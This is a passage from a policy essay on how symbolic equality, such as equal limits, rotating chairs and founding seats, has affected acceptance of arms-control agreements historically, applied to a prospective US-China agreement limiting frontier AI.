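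The British foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, proposed terms that were almost entirely about form. According to the Manawatu Evening Standard's *The Disarmament Conference* (1932), a single convention would replace the Versailles clauses and limit Germany's arms along with everyone else's. The restrictions on Germany would last as long as those on other countries and be revised by the same procedure. Simon also conceded that, if the powers accepted the principle, they could not forbid Germany the kinds of weapon they allowed themselves. The quantities were a matter for later discussion.

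On 11 December 1932 Britain, France and Italy declared that granting Germany "equality of rights in a system which would provide security for all nations" should guide the conference. The second half of that phrase made equality conditional, so France could argue that equality had to wait because no such system existed yet. The Dominion's *Agreement at Geneva* (1932) reported two days after the declaration that the powers had also left the conference to decide how to apply equality. According to Weimarer Republik's *December 1932*, France had resisted any such declaration until the last minute.

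Germany agreed to return. Of the cases here, this one comes closest to showing that recognition can work by itself. Germany had demanded these words and withdrew its refusal when it got them, without gaining a single additional soldier. But the words secured only its attendance, which required no sacrifice from Germany, and its delegation was already sceptical. In its report from Geneva, the Dominion warned that Germany would leave again if it found the practical arrangements unsatisfactory.

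Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, the day before the disarmament conference resumed. In May President Roosevelt told Hjalmar Schacht, the head of Germany's central bank, that Germany must stay at its existing level of armament while the United States supported every effort to reduce other countries' offensive weapons to that level. For Germany this meant an immediate freeze and a common ceiling at some later date. France then proposed a trial period to test German good faith before anyone else began to disarm. Germany refused, and on 14 October 1933 it withdrew from the conference for the second time and gave notice that it was leaving the League of Nations.

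In retrospect, the December declaration looks like a hollow concession, because the powers acknowledged a right and then postponed applying it. But I doubt that applying it promptly would have kept Hitler in the conference. According to *Disarmament Discussions 1932-1934*, the American consul general in Berlin reported a month after the withdrawal that Germany had little interest in other countries' reductions and wanted time and a free hand to rearm. The government that had asked for equal rights lasted only seven weeks after receiving them, so nobody found out whether they would have satisfied it.

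### Congress demands equal numbers

In 1972, the Soviet Union and the United States signed an interim agreement on offensive missiles as part of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). The agreement was mainly a freeze, and the Soviet Union had more launchers when it took effect. It had about 1,600 land-based intercontinental missile launchers, compared with 1,054 for the United States. For missiles on submarines, the agreement allowed the Soviet Union up to 950 launchers and the United States up to 710.

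The United States was nevertheless ahead in most of the ways that mattered. It had about twice as many warheads, because it had learned first how to put several on one missile, and it had far more long-range bombers, which the agreement did not cover. President Nixon's negotiators thought that these advantages made up for the launchers. Senator Henry Jackson did not want to explain this trade-off to voters. He attached an amendment to the resolution approving the agreement, under which Congress asked the president not to accept lower limits on American intercontinental forces than on Soviet ones in any future treaty. The Senate adopted it by 56 votes to 35.

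The next treaty, SALT II, followed his rule. Signed in 1979, it gave each side the same maximum of 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250 by the end of 1981. At that level the Soviet Union would have had to dismantle about 250 systems and the United States hardly any that were in service. Jackson opposed SALT II despite the equal totals, partly because it left the Soviet Union with 308 very large missiles of a kind that the United States did not have and could not build under the treaty. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, President Carter asked the Senate to put off its vote, and the Senate never approved the treaty.

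A leading power's legislature can also demand equal numbers, even when unequal numbers would leave the country stronger overall. An AI agreement could easily run into the same trouble. If China's chips were half as powerful as American ones, a limit that gave each side equal computing power would allow China twice as many chips. The limit would be technically fair, but some senator would surely ask why the president had accepted the smaller number of chips. Allowing each side the same number of chips would look better in Washington, but it would leave China with half as much computing power as the United States.

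### India refuses two classes, and then a single rule

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 explicitly divides its parties into two groups. States that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 are nuclear-weapon states and may keep their weapons. These are the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Every other party promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts inspections to verify this.

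Article VI was the NPT's main concession to the states without nuclear weapons. It is one of the few duties in the treaty that apply to every party in the same words, and it requires them to pursue negotiations in good faith on nuclear disarmament. This promise to negotiate had no deadline and no penalty, whereas the unequal duties took effect immediately and inspectors could check them. The Allies had made a similar promise to Germany at Versailles.

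India refused to sign the treaty. During the negotiations it had asked for a balance of obligations between states with and without nuclear weapons, and it considered Article VI far too weak to provide one. India also feared China, which had defeated it in a border war in 1962 and tested a nuclear weapon in 1964. The treaty would have confirmed a hostile neighbour's right to the bomb while denying it to India. Indian envoys asked the nuclear powers for security guarantees but got none they considered reliable. Resentment at second-class status and fear of China were both reasons to refuse, so the refusal alone does not show how much each mattered.

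India's later decision to block consensus on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 is more revealing, because that treaty has no classes of state. Every party undertakes, in identical words, not to carry out a nuclear explosion. India's negotiators objected that the established nuclear powers could maintain and improve their arsenals in laboratories. Those powers had already carried out some 2,000 tests between them, while India had carried out one. The negotiators wanted the ban linked to a timetable for disarmament. They also resented a clause that prevented the treaty from entering into force unless India ratified it.

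Equal wording did not satisfy India in 1996 because the established powers had already done what the rule would forbid. A state that is behind could raise the same objection to a ban on large training runs. A state that had trained frontier models before the ban would keep them and everything it learned from training them, while a state that arrived late could not do the same training. China has trained large models of its own, so the comparison with India is inexact, but on the day of signing, the gap between what each side already has would matter more than the wording.

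Most countries accepted the NPT's inequality. Scher and colleagues count 191 parties and note that India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons outside the treaty, while North Korea did so after leaving it. Many members had no prospect of building a bomb, and several that could have built one, such as Japan and West Germany, had American protection. A treaty with two classes of member can therefore attract nearly every country and still miss the capable states whose consent matters most. India gave up little by waiting, since the United States agreed in 2005 to open civil nuclear trade with it without requiring it to join the treaty.

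### Chemical weapons and a ceiling of zero

India acted differently on chemical weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, forbids every party, including those that already had chemical weapons, to develop, produce, keep or use them, and requires parties to destroy any they have. India signed at once, ratified in 1996, and declared a stockpile of about 1,000 tonnes that it had previously denied having. It stayed in the treaty and took on the burden of destroying the stockpile, which it finished in 2009.

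The Chemical Weapons Convention works like a common ceiling of zero in the chip example, so the states with the most weapons had to give up the most. Russia had to destroy about 40,000 tonnes of chemical agents and the United States about 28,000. Both missed the final deadline of 2012, Russia by five years and the United States by eleven. A trailing state could still see the leaders giving up far more than it did, though late.

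Equal treatment does not by itself explain which treaties India accepts, as the test-ban case shows. By the 1990s most armies thought chemical weapons had limited military use, and India did not depend on them to deter China, so it gave up much less security than it would have by renouncing the bomb. The convention also restricts trade in certain chemicals with states that stay outside, which gave a country with a large chemical industry a commercial reason to join. Equal treatment probably helped, but no one can say that it would have been enough if the weapons had been more useful.

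Equal obligations in a treaty can fail to satisfy a state because of an inequality outside it. Egypt has never joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and it links its refusal to Israel's position outside the NPT. In Egypt's view, an equal ban on chemical weapons would leave Israel with nuclear weapons and Egypt with nothing to set against them. China could similarly argue that an equal limit on AI training would be less equal if the United States continued to restrict chip sales under a separate law.

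Equal rules must also be enforced equally. Any party to the convention may request a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another. The law Congress passed in 1998 to implement the convention gave the president power to refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, even though the international obligation remained the same for every party. Inspectors under an AI agreement would want to enter data centres where companies keep their most valuable secrets, so the pressure for a similar exception would be at least as strong.

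### The limits in draft AI treaties

No government has proposed a treaty limiting frontier AI. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, warned against expecting one from the American-Chinese dialogue planned for September 2026. Researchers have nevertheless published detailed drafts, and nearly all rely on identical limits for every state.

The MIRI draft is the most explicit that a small country and a superpower would have the same duties. "Each Party" must refrain from developing superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Each must ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and, for models that predate the agreement, further training above 10²³ FLOP. Runs of more than 10²² FLOP need advance approval. Each party must also move any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips into a declared facility within 120 days.

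Member countries would not all have the same powers. An Executive Council, made up at first of the United States and China, would run the agreement, and either country could veto the technical body's decisions. A training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in any member country would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors present at the site. This makes Washington and Beijing equals. Chinese officials could stop a training run in California, a form of recognition that no American government has come close to offering. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that the opening article is modelled on the NPT's, and the agreement also resembles the NPT in giving other countries a lesser status. France, Japan and India could join the council's discussions when it invited them.

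The ban would bind both leading countries at once. Scher and colleagues put the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴, so both exceed the limit, as did between 50 and 100 models by the middle of 2025. Countries without such models would have no current activity to stop and would give up only the ambition to build them. The draft acknowledges that it "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI", but the United States would keep some of its advantage. An American company could no longer extend its lead by training a larger model, but it could keep using the models it had already trained, and the United States would still have more chips to run them on.

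Equal thresholds also favor developers with better algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic progress cuts the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. If American developers were a year ahead, Chinese developers would need a run of 3 × 10²⁴ to match an American run at the 10²⁴ limit, and that would be illegal. The draft also bans research into better algorithms, but this would only stop the gap from growing, not close it.

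R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* argues on similar grounds that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage, because a model's size does not reliably indicate its capability. This is too pessimistic about counting, since inspectors can count chips and estimate FLOP, but it is fair to warn that those totals may not indicate capability either. Tonnage was an imperfect measure too, as the argument about Pacific bases showed, but a 35,000-ton battleship did not triple in power every year, as AI developed within a fixed compute limit can.

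Other proposals set the threshold elsewhere, and its level determines who is affected first. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found suggestions ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. The lowest would immediately cover universities and small companies in dozens of countries, while the highest would mostly affect a few American and Chinese companies. They propose a threshold above which a network of government AI safety institutes would audit developers and could order a pause. A high threshold of this kind would affect the leading power's companies first and give the follower some room to grow.

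Several proposals would lower the threshold as algorithms improved, so a state that accepted today's threshold would also have to accept the decisions of whoever set later ones. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could change the threshold for thirty days in an emergency, after which the change would need the agreement of both the United States and China. *The Closing Window* (2026), which builds on the same draft, adds that if anyone created catastrophically dangerous models, inspectors would have to monitor the running of AI systems as well as their training, even on small clusters. Countries that had never trained a frontier model would then face inspection because of models that other countries had built.

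Plan A, the agreement in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, limits capability directly. In this scenario, written by a group of American forecasters, the United States and China would let their companies train models up to a single capability ceiling. The two countries would raise the ceiling together at the same rate, before a long pause at about the level of the best human experts. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the project, says China might agree because it is losing the race, so "an enforced tie would be in their favor". As with the ceiling at 10 million chips, Beijing would be accepting a chance to catch up, so its consent would not show that equal wording had satisfied it.

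Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, sees that as the plan's weakness. The terms that would attract China, such as access to algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones Washington would be least willing to grant. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. The chip example leads to the same deadlock, because every rule in it either preserves the ratio or lets the follower close the gap, even if the obligations are called identical.

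The leader also has a security reason to be reluctant. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leader and a follower six months behind. If the follower secretly broke the agreement while the leader stood still, it would need 12 months to catch up, or only 4.4 months if it had as much compute as the leader. Deterring it in the second case would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If a common ceiling on chips let the follower match the leader's compute, the leader would therefore have less time to react to cheating.

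Even without such a ceiling, compute keeps growing during the pause in Gan's model, and the warning time shrinks. In his main example, neither side has enough reason to go on cooperating after about 19 months, or about 32 if monitoring costs half as much. Plan A's pause is supposed to last five years. Gan describes his numbers as illustrative, and they depend on assumptions about national interests that nobody can measure, so they deserve little weight. It is more believable that growing compute weakens the incentive to cooperate. That gives a leading power a respectable reason to prefer a freeze on chips, the rule a trailing power has most reason to resent.

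For third countries, the limits are less of an obstacle than the governing arrangements. Plan A would admit them roughly as observers without a proper vote, in return for data centres, access to the models and a share of the wealth. The MIRI draft would let only members own or operate the supervised chips, so a country that refused to join would lose access to them. Many governments would probably accept those terms, as most accepted the NPT's. India, which never signed the NPT, could reasonably object that the new terms are too similar.

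## Does sharing or rotating the chair win acceptance?

A leading power that refuses to part with chips can still let its rival chair meetings. The offer requires little of the leading power, and its value to the rival depends on the chair's powers, which vary widely between institutions.

### What a chair controls

In most international talks the chair proposes the agenda, decides the order of speakers, circulates drafts and sums up what the meeting has agreed. Drafting usually gives the chair the most influence, because once dozens of delegations have filled a text with rival wordings, somebody has to produce a clean version, and any government that objects to it then has to explain why. In May 1996 the Dutch diplomat Jaap Ramaker, who chaired the committee negotiating the nuclear test ban, replaced a draft full of disputed passages with his own text. States signed a revised version that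 September.

The chair's summing up also matters because many bodies decide by consensus. *United Nations Special Session On Disarmament*, a report by the US Congress's auditors, the GAO, describes consensus as the absence of a formal objection. Delegations with doubts put them on the record instead of voting no, and the chair judges whether an objection is serious enough to stop the decision. At the Cancún climate conference in 2010, Bolivia objected to the final agreement, but the Mexican foreign minister, Patricia Espinosa, who was presiding, declared it adopted.

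A chair has no extra votes and cannot spend other states' money or ratify anything for them. The members can overrule the chair, but the chair can often delay a decision it has no power to prevent. In August 1950 the Soviet ambassador Jacob Malik ended a boycott of the UN Security Council because his turn as president had come. He began by ruling that the delegate from Taiwan could not sit for China, and the members voted him down. He then used procedural disputes to keep the council from acting on the Korean War until his month ran out.

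A trailing power that receives such an offer should therefore ask whether the chair writes the draft and how long the term lasts. Ramaker had real power as chair, but someone who presides for a month over a body whose agenda needs every member's consent has very little.

### Two co-chairmen and an empty seat

The Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee opened in Geneva in March 1962 with five Western members, five from the Soviet bloc and eight non-aligned ones. The United States and the Soviet Union were its permanent co-chairs and set the agenda together. This gave the Soviet Union equal standing even though the United States had several times as many nuclear warheads. Moscow had been asking for such parity. In 1960 Nikita Khrushchev proposed replacing the UN Secretary-General with three officials, one of them from the Soviet bloc.

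The Soviet Union stayed in the committee and signed the treaties it produced. But it had helped write them, and it secretly broke the biological weapons treaty, so its signatures are weak evidence that sharing the chair led to restraint.

Sharing the chair left the other members with less influence. In August 1967 the co-chairmen presented identical drafts of the NPT, with the article on inspections blank because they had not yet agreed on it. Non-aligned members were amending a text the superpowers had written, though they won several changes, including the duty in Article VI to negotiate on disarmament.

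France left its seat on the Geneva committee empty from the first day. President de Gaulle wanted the nuclear powers to negotiate among themselves about scrapping their weapons, and he thought a test ban would stop France while leaving the American and Soviet arsenals intact. His reasons at the time had little to do with the joint chair, which later became a regular French complaint. The People's Republic of China was not invited in 1962 and did not hold China's seat at the UN until 1971. After that it stayed away from Geneva, dismissing the committee as a tool of the two superpowers.

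GAO reports that by the mid-1970s many other governments were unhappy with the slow progress and the absence of France and China, and wanted a forum open to every state. The non-aligned countries proposed a special session of the UN General Assembly, and all 149 members sent delegations to New York in May 1978. There the French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, called for a new negotiating body with closer ties to the UN and no joint chair. China's foreign minister, Huang Hua, attacked superpower control of disarmament talks more generally.

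A draft that the United Nations (1978) circulated on 16 June would have dispersed the co-chairmen's powers, leaving very little of them to the new chair. The chair would rotate among all the members, the committee would adopt its own agenda and decide by consensus, and an executive secretary chosen by the UN Secretary-General would organise the timetable. The session's final document kept most of this design. It gave the committee 40 members, including all five nuclear-weapon states, and a different chair every month.

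France took its seat when the new Committee on Disarmament opened in January 1979. China followed in February 1980.

### What the new seats were worth

The French case is the better evidence that changing the chair can win acceptance. France had publicly asked for an end to the joint chair, and it joined within seven months of that change, without receiving money or technology. In the experiments on symbolic concessions, a gesture could work if it was what the recipient wanted to hear, and ending the joint chair may have been such a gesture for France.

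But France had also changed. De Gaulle had resigned in 1969, and by 1978 France had missile submarines on patrol and had moved its nuclear tests underground, so it already had much of what he had feared negotiators would deny it. The new body was also larger and closer to the UN, as Giscard had wanted. Nobody can separate the effects of these changes from that of the chair.

The link between rotation and acceptance is weaker for China, which waited a year after rotation began before taking part. During that year, China opened diplomatic relations with the United States, Deng Xiaoping's government began its economic reforms, and Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan. Any of these could explain why China wanted to take part.

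France and China also did not have to give up anything to take their seats. Under the consensus rule, they could block any limit on their own weapons, and both continued nuclear testing until 1996. The superpowers gave up little too, because they negotiated limits on their missiles in separate talks without French or Chinese delegates.

GAO credits the jointly chaired committee with a part in five treaties. Its successor has produced two.

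| Treaty | Chair | France | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial test ban, 1963 | Joint | Never joined | Never joined |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Joint | Joined in 1992 | Joined in 1992 |
| Ban on nuclear weapons on the seabed, 1971 | Joint | Never joined | Joined in 1991 |
| Biological weapons ban, 1972 | Joint | Joined in 1984 | Joined in 1984 |
| Ban on environmental warfare, 1977 | Joint | Never joined | Joined in 2005 |
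| Chemical weapons ban, 1993 | Rotating | Signed at once, ratified in 1995 | Signed at once, ratified in 1997 |
| Comprehensive test ban, 1996 | Rotating | Signed at once, ratified in 1998 | Signed at once, has not ratified |

France and China helped negotiate the last two treaties and signed both immediately, which is an improvement on the earlier record. The end of the Cold War explains some of that improvement, since both also joined the NPT in 1992, even though the superpowers had drafted it without them. During the test ban talks, each carried out a last series of nuclear tests, then signed once it had finished and thought it could do without more.

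The committee, which became the Conference on Disarmament in 1984, has produced no treaty since 1996, partly because its presidency rotates. Presidents now serve for four weeks, so there are six a year, and each has barely begun consulting before the next takes over.

The consensus rule has done more harm. In 2009 the conference adopted a programme of work that included talks on a ban on producing fissile material, the uranium and plutonium used in nuclear weapons. Pakistan then kept the talks from starting, arguing that a ban on new production would lock in India's larger stockpile. A trailing power would object to a freeze on AI chips for the same reason. Pakistan did not drop its objection when it held the presidency in 2016.

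The 1978 reform brought France and China into the conference on terms that let any member block its work. The conference might have achieved more by voting, but France and China would then have had much less reason to join. An AI body that offered China a rotating chair and a veto would probably get China's attendance just as easily, and could end up just as deadlocked.

The conference has 65 members, and each presides about once every eleven years, in alphabetical order. That is not much of a distinction, but governments seem to think it confers some recognition. Canada boycotted the conference while North Korea presided in 2011, and the American ambassador walked out when Syria took over in 2018.

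### The AI summits and the UN dialogue

The chair of the international AI summits changes with the host. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and co-hosted the second with South Korea in Seoul in May 2024. France and India co-chaired the Paris summit in February 2025, and India hosted the next in New Delhi a year later.

Each host shaped the agenda. Britain focused the Bletchley summit on the dangers of the most advanced models. France gave much more time to investment in Paris, and India gave much more to development and access in New Delhi. India had good reason to prefer those subjects, since it has more to gain from the spread of AI than from limits on companies elsewhere. A leading power that shares the chair to win support for restraint has to expect the new chair to prefer other subjects.

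The number of signatures grew as the chair moved from country to country. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley declaration, about sixty countries signed in Paris, and more than eighty signed in New Delhi. The United States refused to sign in Paris but signed in New Delhi. China signed all three declarations without ever holding the chair, so holding the chair cannot explain its support. It did not sign the ministers' statement in Seoul. None of these texts requires a government to limit anything. The closest thing to a limit was a promise by sixteen companies in Seoul, including China's Zhipu AI, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves.

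The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025 and set its first meeting for Geneva in July 2026. It has two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The first were the ambassadors of Estonia and El Salvador. Some scientific bodies pair their chairs in the same way, and the research institute IIASA divided its top posts between East and West during the Cold War. The co-chairs of the Global Dialogue write the summary of the discussion, which gives them some influence over what governments take up next, but the summary is not binding and military AI is outside their remit.

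The pairing gives rich and poor countries equal rank, but it does not address the split between Washington and Beijing. China's Foreign Ministry wants the UN to play a central role in AI governance, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. President Trump says the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, VOA reports. The United States is therefore the reluctant party, and as the leading power it does not need more rank.

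### One dialogue with two names

American and Chinese officials held their first government dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024 (Sun, 2026, *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*). Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on new talks in Beijing in May 2026. Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun then called China and the United States "two leading AI powers" in a statement on the Chinese government's website, gov.cn. Bilateral talks suit that claim because neither government has to accept a lower rank than the other.

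After Xi's visit to Washington in September, the two governments announced different names for the talks. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), by the staff of ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both announcements. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with a next exchange "by November 2026". The Chinese government announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", with a next exchange "in November 2026". Each government put its own country first, as treaty-makers have long done in their own copies of a text. This custom, called the *alternat*, ensures that neither government comes second in its own copy.

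"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, and the White House said both sides had agreed to use it. The Chinese announcement still used "AI". Beijing's Foreign Ministry said it respected the American term and attached importance to it, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). China, the trailing power, made a symbolic concession to the leading one and gave up very little by doing so.

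The two sides also describe the wider relationship differently. In May, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) based it on "fairness and reciprocity", and its September announcement, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), used the same two ideas in its title. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* notes that Chinese official accounts of the September summit used "respect, fairness and reciprocity", which puts respect first. Guo applied all three principles to the AI dialogue. Trump's trade policy uses "reciprocal" mainly for tariffs, whereas Beijing seems to mean treatment as an equal, so each government can use the word at home without accepting the other's meaning.

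The day after the announcement, Trump undercut the parity by telling reporters that America was "leading by a lot" and that he was "not looking to open it up" to China, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Two days later, Guo still called the dialogue an important pathway for global AI governance. Beijing may have ignored the slight because it valued the format, or because the talks were useful in other ways.

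The first AI session took place inside the regular economic and trade consultations, China's Commerce Ministry said in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). That gives Beijing an obvious place to bring up chip controls. It also makes it very hard to tell what the AI dialogue achieved, because the same summit extended a truce in the trade war and the two governments were working on tariff cuts covering about $30 billion of goods.

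The United States and China have agreed to exchange information on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), expects the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. They also plan a channel for warning each other about serious incidents, although Berkowitz points out that nobody has said which incidents would count. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own companies report incidents.

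A duty to report accidents would require more of a government than a seat in the talks does. The duty would be a burden to a government that meant to hide its companies' accidents, so accepting it would be some evidence of a government's intentions, but the duty would not limit what either side builds.

### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, which China was hosting. Xi greeted Trump at the airport, which CNA says he had not done for any foreign leader since taking office in 2013. James Chen, a scholar of diplomacy at Tamkang University in Taipei, told CNA that Trump had in turn raised Xi's international stature to an unprecedented level.

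Three days before the meeting, Washington had restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries had objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). China's standing rose in the same week that its access to capability fell, so the Shenzhen meeting gives some idea of what a country can gain from recognition alone.

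It obtained very little in writing. According to the Chinese account of the meeting, the two leaders agreed to draw up "an action plan" for a stable relationship. In the same account, Xi said that the two countries should cooperate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, but this was his proposal, not a joint commitment. The White House had not published its own account when CNA wrote its analysis.

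Trump and Xi's promise to keep humans involved in military AI decisions, which Bessent disclosed afterwards, remained oral. Bessent told CNBC that the two countries' competition for AI supremacy would not affect the agreement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In Lima in November 2024, President Biden and Xi had agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. That commitment was narrower, but both governments published it, so either side can quote it to the other.

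On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would contain or when negotiations would begin. Experts had expected a session of the AI dialogue around the summit, but the press accounts from Shenzhen do not mention one.

Beijing may have wanted warm relations mainly to protect its access to chips. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, says in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* that China badly needs to stop further export controls and that Trump is its best hope of stopping them. China's Commerce Ministry was threatening countermeasures in the same week. If she is right, the honours served to protect China's access to capability and would lose much of their value if the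 controls kept tightening.

Russia received the clearest recognition of status. Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi for about 90 minutes, in the first meeting of the three countries' leaders. Sputnik's *APEC Summit* (2026) reports that he called it a new page in the history of diplomacy and asked for more such talks. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) suggests that Russians would like people to see it as "Yalta 2.0", after the 1945 conference where Stalin, Roosevelt and Churchill planned the post-war order. But Putin had to wait to join the other two because they had stayed on for lunch.

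Russia gave almost nothing in return. The full text of the leaders' declaration, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four points, which cover UN reform, fuel supplies, nuclear risk and the limits of international courts. None mentions AI. Putin said at his closing press conference that Russia had dropped the idea of a limited ceasefire in Ukraine.

The nuclear point may matter more for China. It commits the three countries to a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. In June 2020, China refused to join American arms talks with Russia in Vienna, saying its arsenal was far too small, and American negotiators put Chinese flags in front of empty seats. Six years later, at a summit it hosted, China agreed to three-way talks. Hosting may have made that easier, but a dialogue about risk is also a much smaller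 request than a limit on warheads, and China's arsenal had roughly doubled since 2020.

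## What is a founding seat worth?

A founding member of an institution may hold a title, a part in writing the rules, or a lasting right to decide. The United Nations counts 51 states as original members, a title that carries no powers today. Fifty of them sent delegations to San Francisco in 1945 and could propose changes to the draft charter, although the great powers had settled most of it beforehand. Five took permanent seats on the Security Council and a veto, which they still have. India is an original member and has sought a permanent seat for decades.

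A government that accepts a founding seat may therefore expect much more than the giver intends.

### Russia and the NATO councils

In early 1997 NATO was preparing to admit Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic. Russia objected but could not stop it, and the allies offered Moscow a charter and a joint council. According to the declassified American record of a summit in Helsinki that March, President Boris Yeltsin told President Bill Clinton that enlargement was still a mistake, and that he would sign an agreement with NATO only because he had to. He also asked Clinton to promise privately that NATO would never admit former Soviet republics, and Clinton refused.

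Yeltsin and the leaders of NATO's sixteen members signed the Founding Act in Paris on 27 May. Russia had wanted a binding treaty but got a political commitment. The act set up a Permanent Joint Council in which the two sides would consult and, where possible, decide and act together, but neither could veto the other's actions. NATO also declared that it had no intention, plan or reason to put nuclear weapons in the new member states, so Russia got some military reassurance along with the seat.

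Yeltsin told Russians that the council would work by consensus and that nothing would go through if Russia objected. This was true of joint decisions, but NATO could still act on its own. Clinton understood this. Strobe Talbott, who handled Russia policy at the State Department, recalls in his memoir *The Russia Hand* (2002) that Clinton said in private that the Russians could sit in the same room as NATO and join in whatever everyone agreed on, but could not stop anything and could show their disapproval only by leaving.

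Less than two years later, on 24 March 1999, NATO began bombing Yugoslavia over its treatment of Albanians in Kosovo. It did so without authorisation from the Security Council, where Russia would have vetoed it. The joint council had discussed Kosovo, but the allies usually agreed on a position among themselves before meeting the Russians. Russia responded to the bombing by suspending its participation in the joint council. Yeltsin told Clinton by telephone on the day the bombing began that he had worked hard to turn Russians towards the West and was now losing all of it, according to the declassified record of the call.

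If the experiments on sham consultation apply to governments, Russia should have been angrier than a similar state that never had a seat. China offers a rough comparison, since it also opposed the war but had no council with NATO. It broke off arms control and human rights talks with Washington only in May, after American bombs had hit its embassy in Belgrade. Russia reacted sooner, but it was also closer to Serbia and had just seen three former allies join NATO, so it had more reason to be angry regardless of the council. Russia's breach with NATO also didn't last, and the two were discussing Kosovo again by July 1999 and other subjects by May 2000.

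The attacks of 11 September 2001 gave the United States a reason to want better relations with Russia, and in May 2002 the NATO-Russia Council replaced the Permanent Joint Council. Russia and the nineteen allies now sat as twenty individual members and decided by consensus, and the allies were no longer supposed to arrive with an agreed position. As a safeguard, any ally could still take a subject back to NATO's own council, where Russia had no seat. Russia complained when NATO admitted seven more countries in 2004, three of them former Soviet republics, but it stayed in the NATO-Russia Council.

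When Russia went to war with Georgia in August 2008, its ambassador to NATO asked for an emergency meeting of the council and said that the United States had blocked it. The allies soon suspended formal meetings. The 2002 rules gave Russia a better seat than the 1997 rules had, but Russia could not make the other members meet.

### Eight leaders and seven finance ministers

Russia had also wanted a place in the G7, the group of leading industrial democracies. At Helsinki, Clinton offered Yeltsin a fuller part in that year's summit in Denver, partly to make NATO's enlargement easier for Russia to accept, and in 1998 the group became the G8. The finance ministers kept meeting as seven. They had a fair reason to leave Russia out, because it relied partly on loans from the IMF, where the seven had great influence, and in August 1998 it defaulted on some of its debt. But leaving it out also excluded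 Russia from the meetings that mattered most to its economy.

Russia took its turn hosting the G8 in St Petersburg in 2006. After it annexed Crimea in 2014, the other seven members skipped a planned summit in Sochi and met in Brussels without it. The G8 had no treaty, so they did not have to amend one to exclude Russia.

Moscow persistently asked for the G8 seat, so it clearly valued the honour. There is much less evidence that the honour changed its position on NATO. Yeltsin himself said at Helsinki that he had no alternative, and the IMF's money and the nuclear pledge came in the same period. The titles probably helped him present a defeat to the Russian public, though he had to exaggerate the council's powers to do it.

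### A seat that comes with being advanced

India has had something closer to a lasting right. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes civil nuclear power and inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. Its Board of Governors approves inspection agreements and can report a state to the Security Council. Twelve countries, including India, negotiated the statute in Washington in 1956. They agreed that each year the outgoing Board would designate to the next Board the members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy including the production of source materials", first worldwide and then in each region with no member on the worldwide list.

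The rule names no country, yet India has qualified every year, at first as the most advanced state in South Asia. India kept its seat after refusing to join the NPT and setting off a nuclear explosion in 1974, because the criterion is technical and doesn't depend on good behaviour. It gave up little in return. It accepted inspections at particular plants, usually because a foreign supplier insisted, and kept the rest of its programme closed. For decades it could argue on the Board about the inspection of other countries while refusing full inspection itself.

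South Africa got its seat under the same rule, helped by the wording about source materials because it mined a great deal of uranium. It held the seat for twenty years, until June 1977, when the Board, in one vote on how to apply the rule, designated Egypt as the most advanced state in Africa. South Africa was already running a pilot uranium enrichment plant, and nobody seriously thought Egypt was ahead, but most members no longer wanted to sit with the apartheid government.

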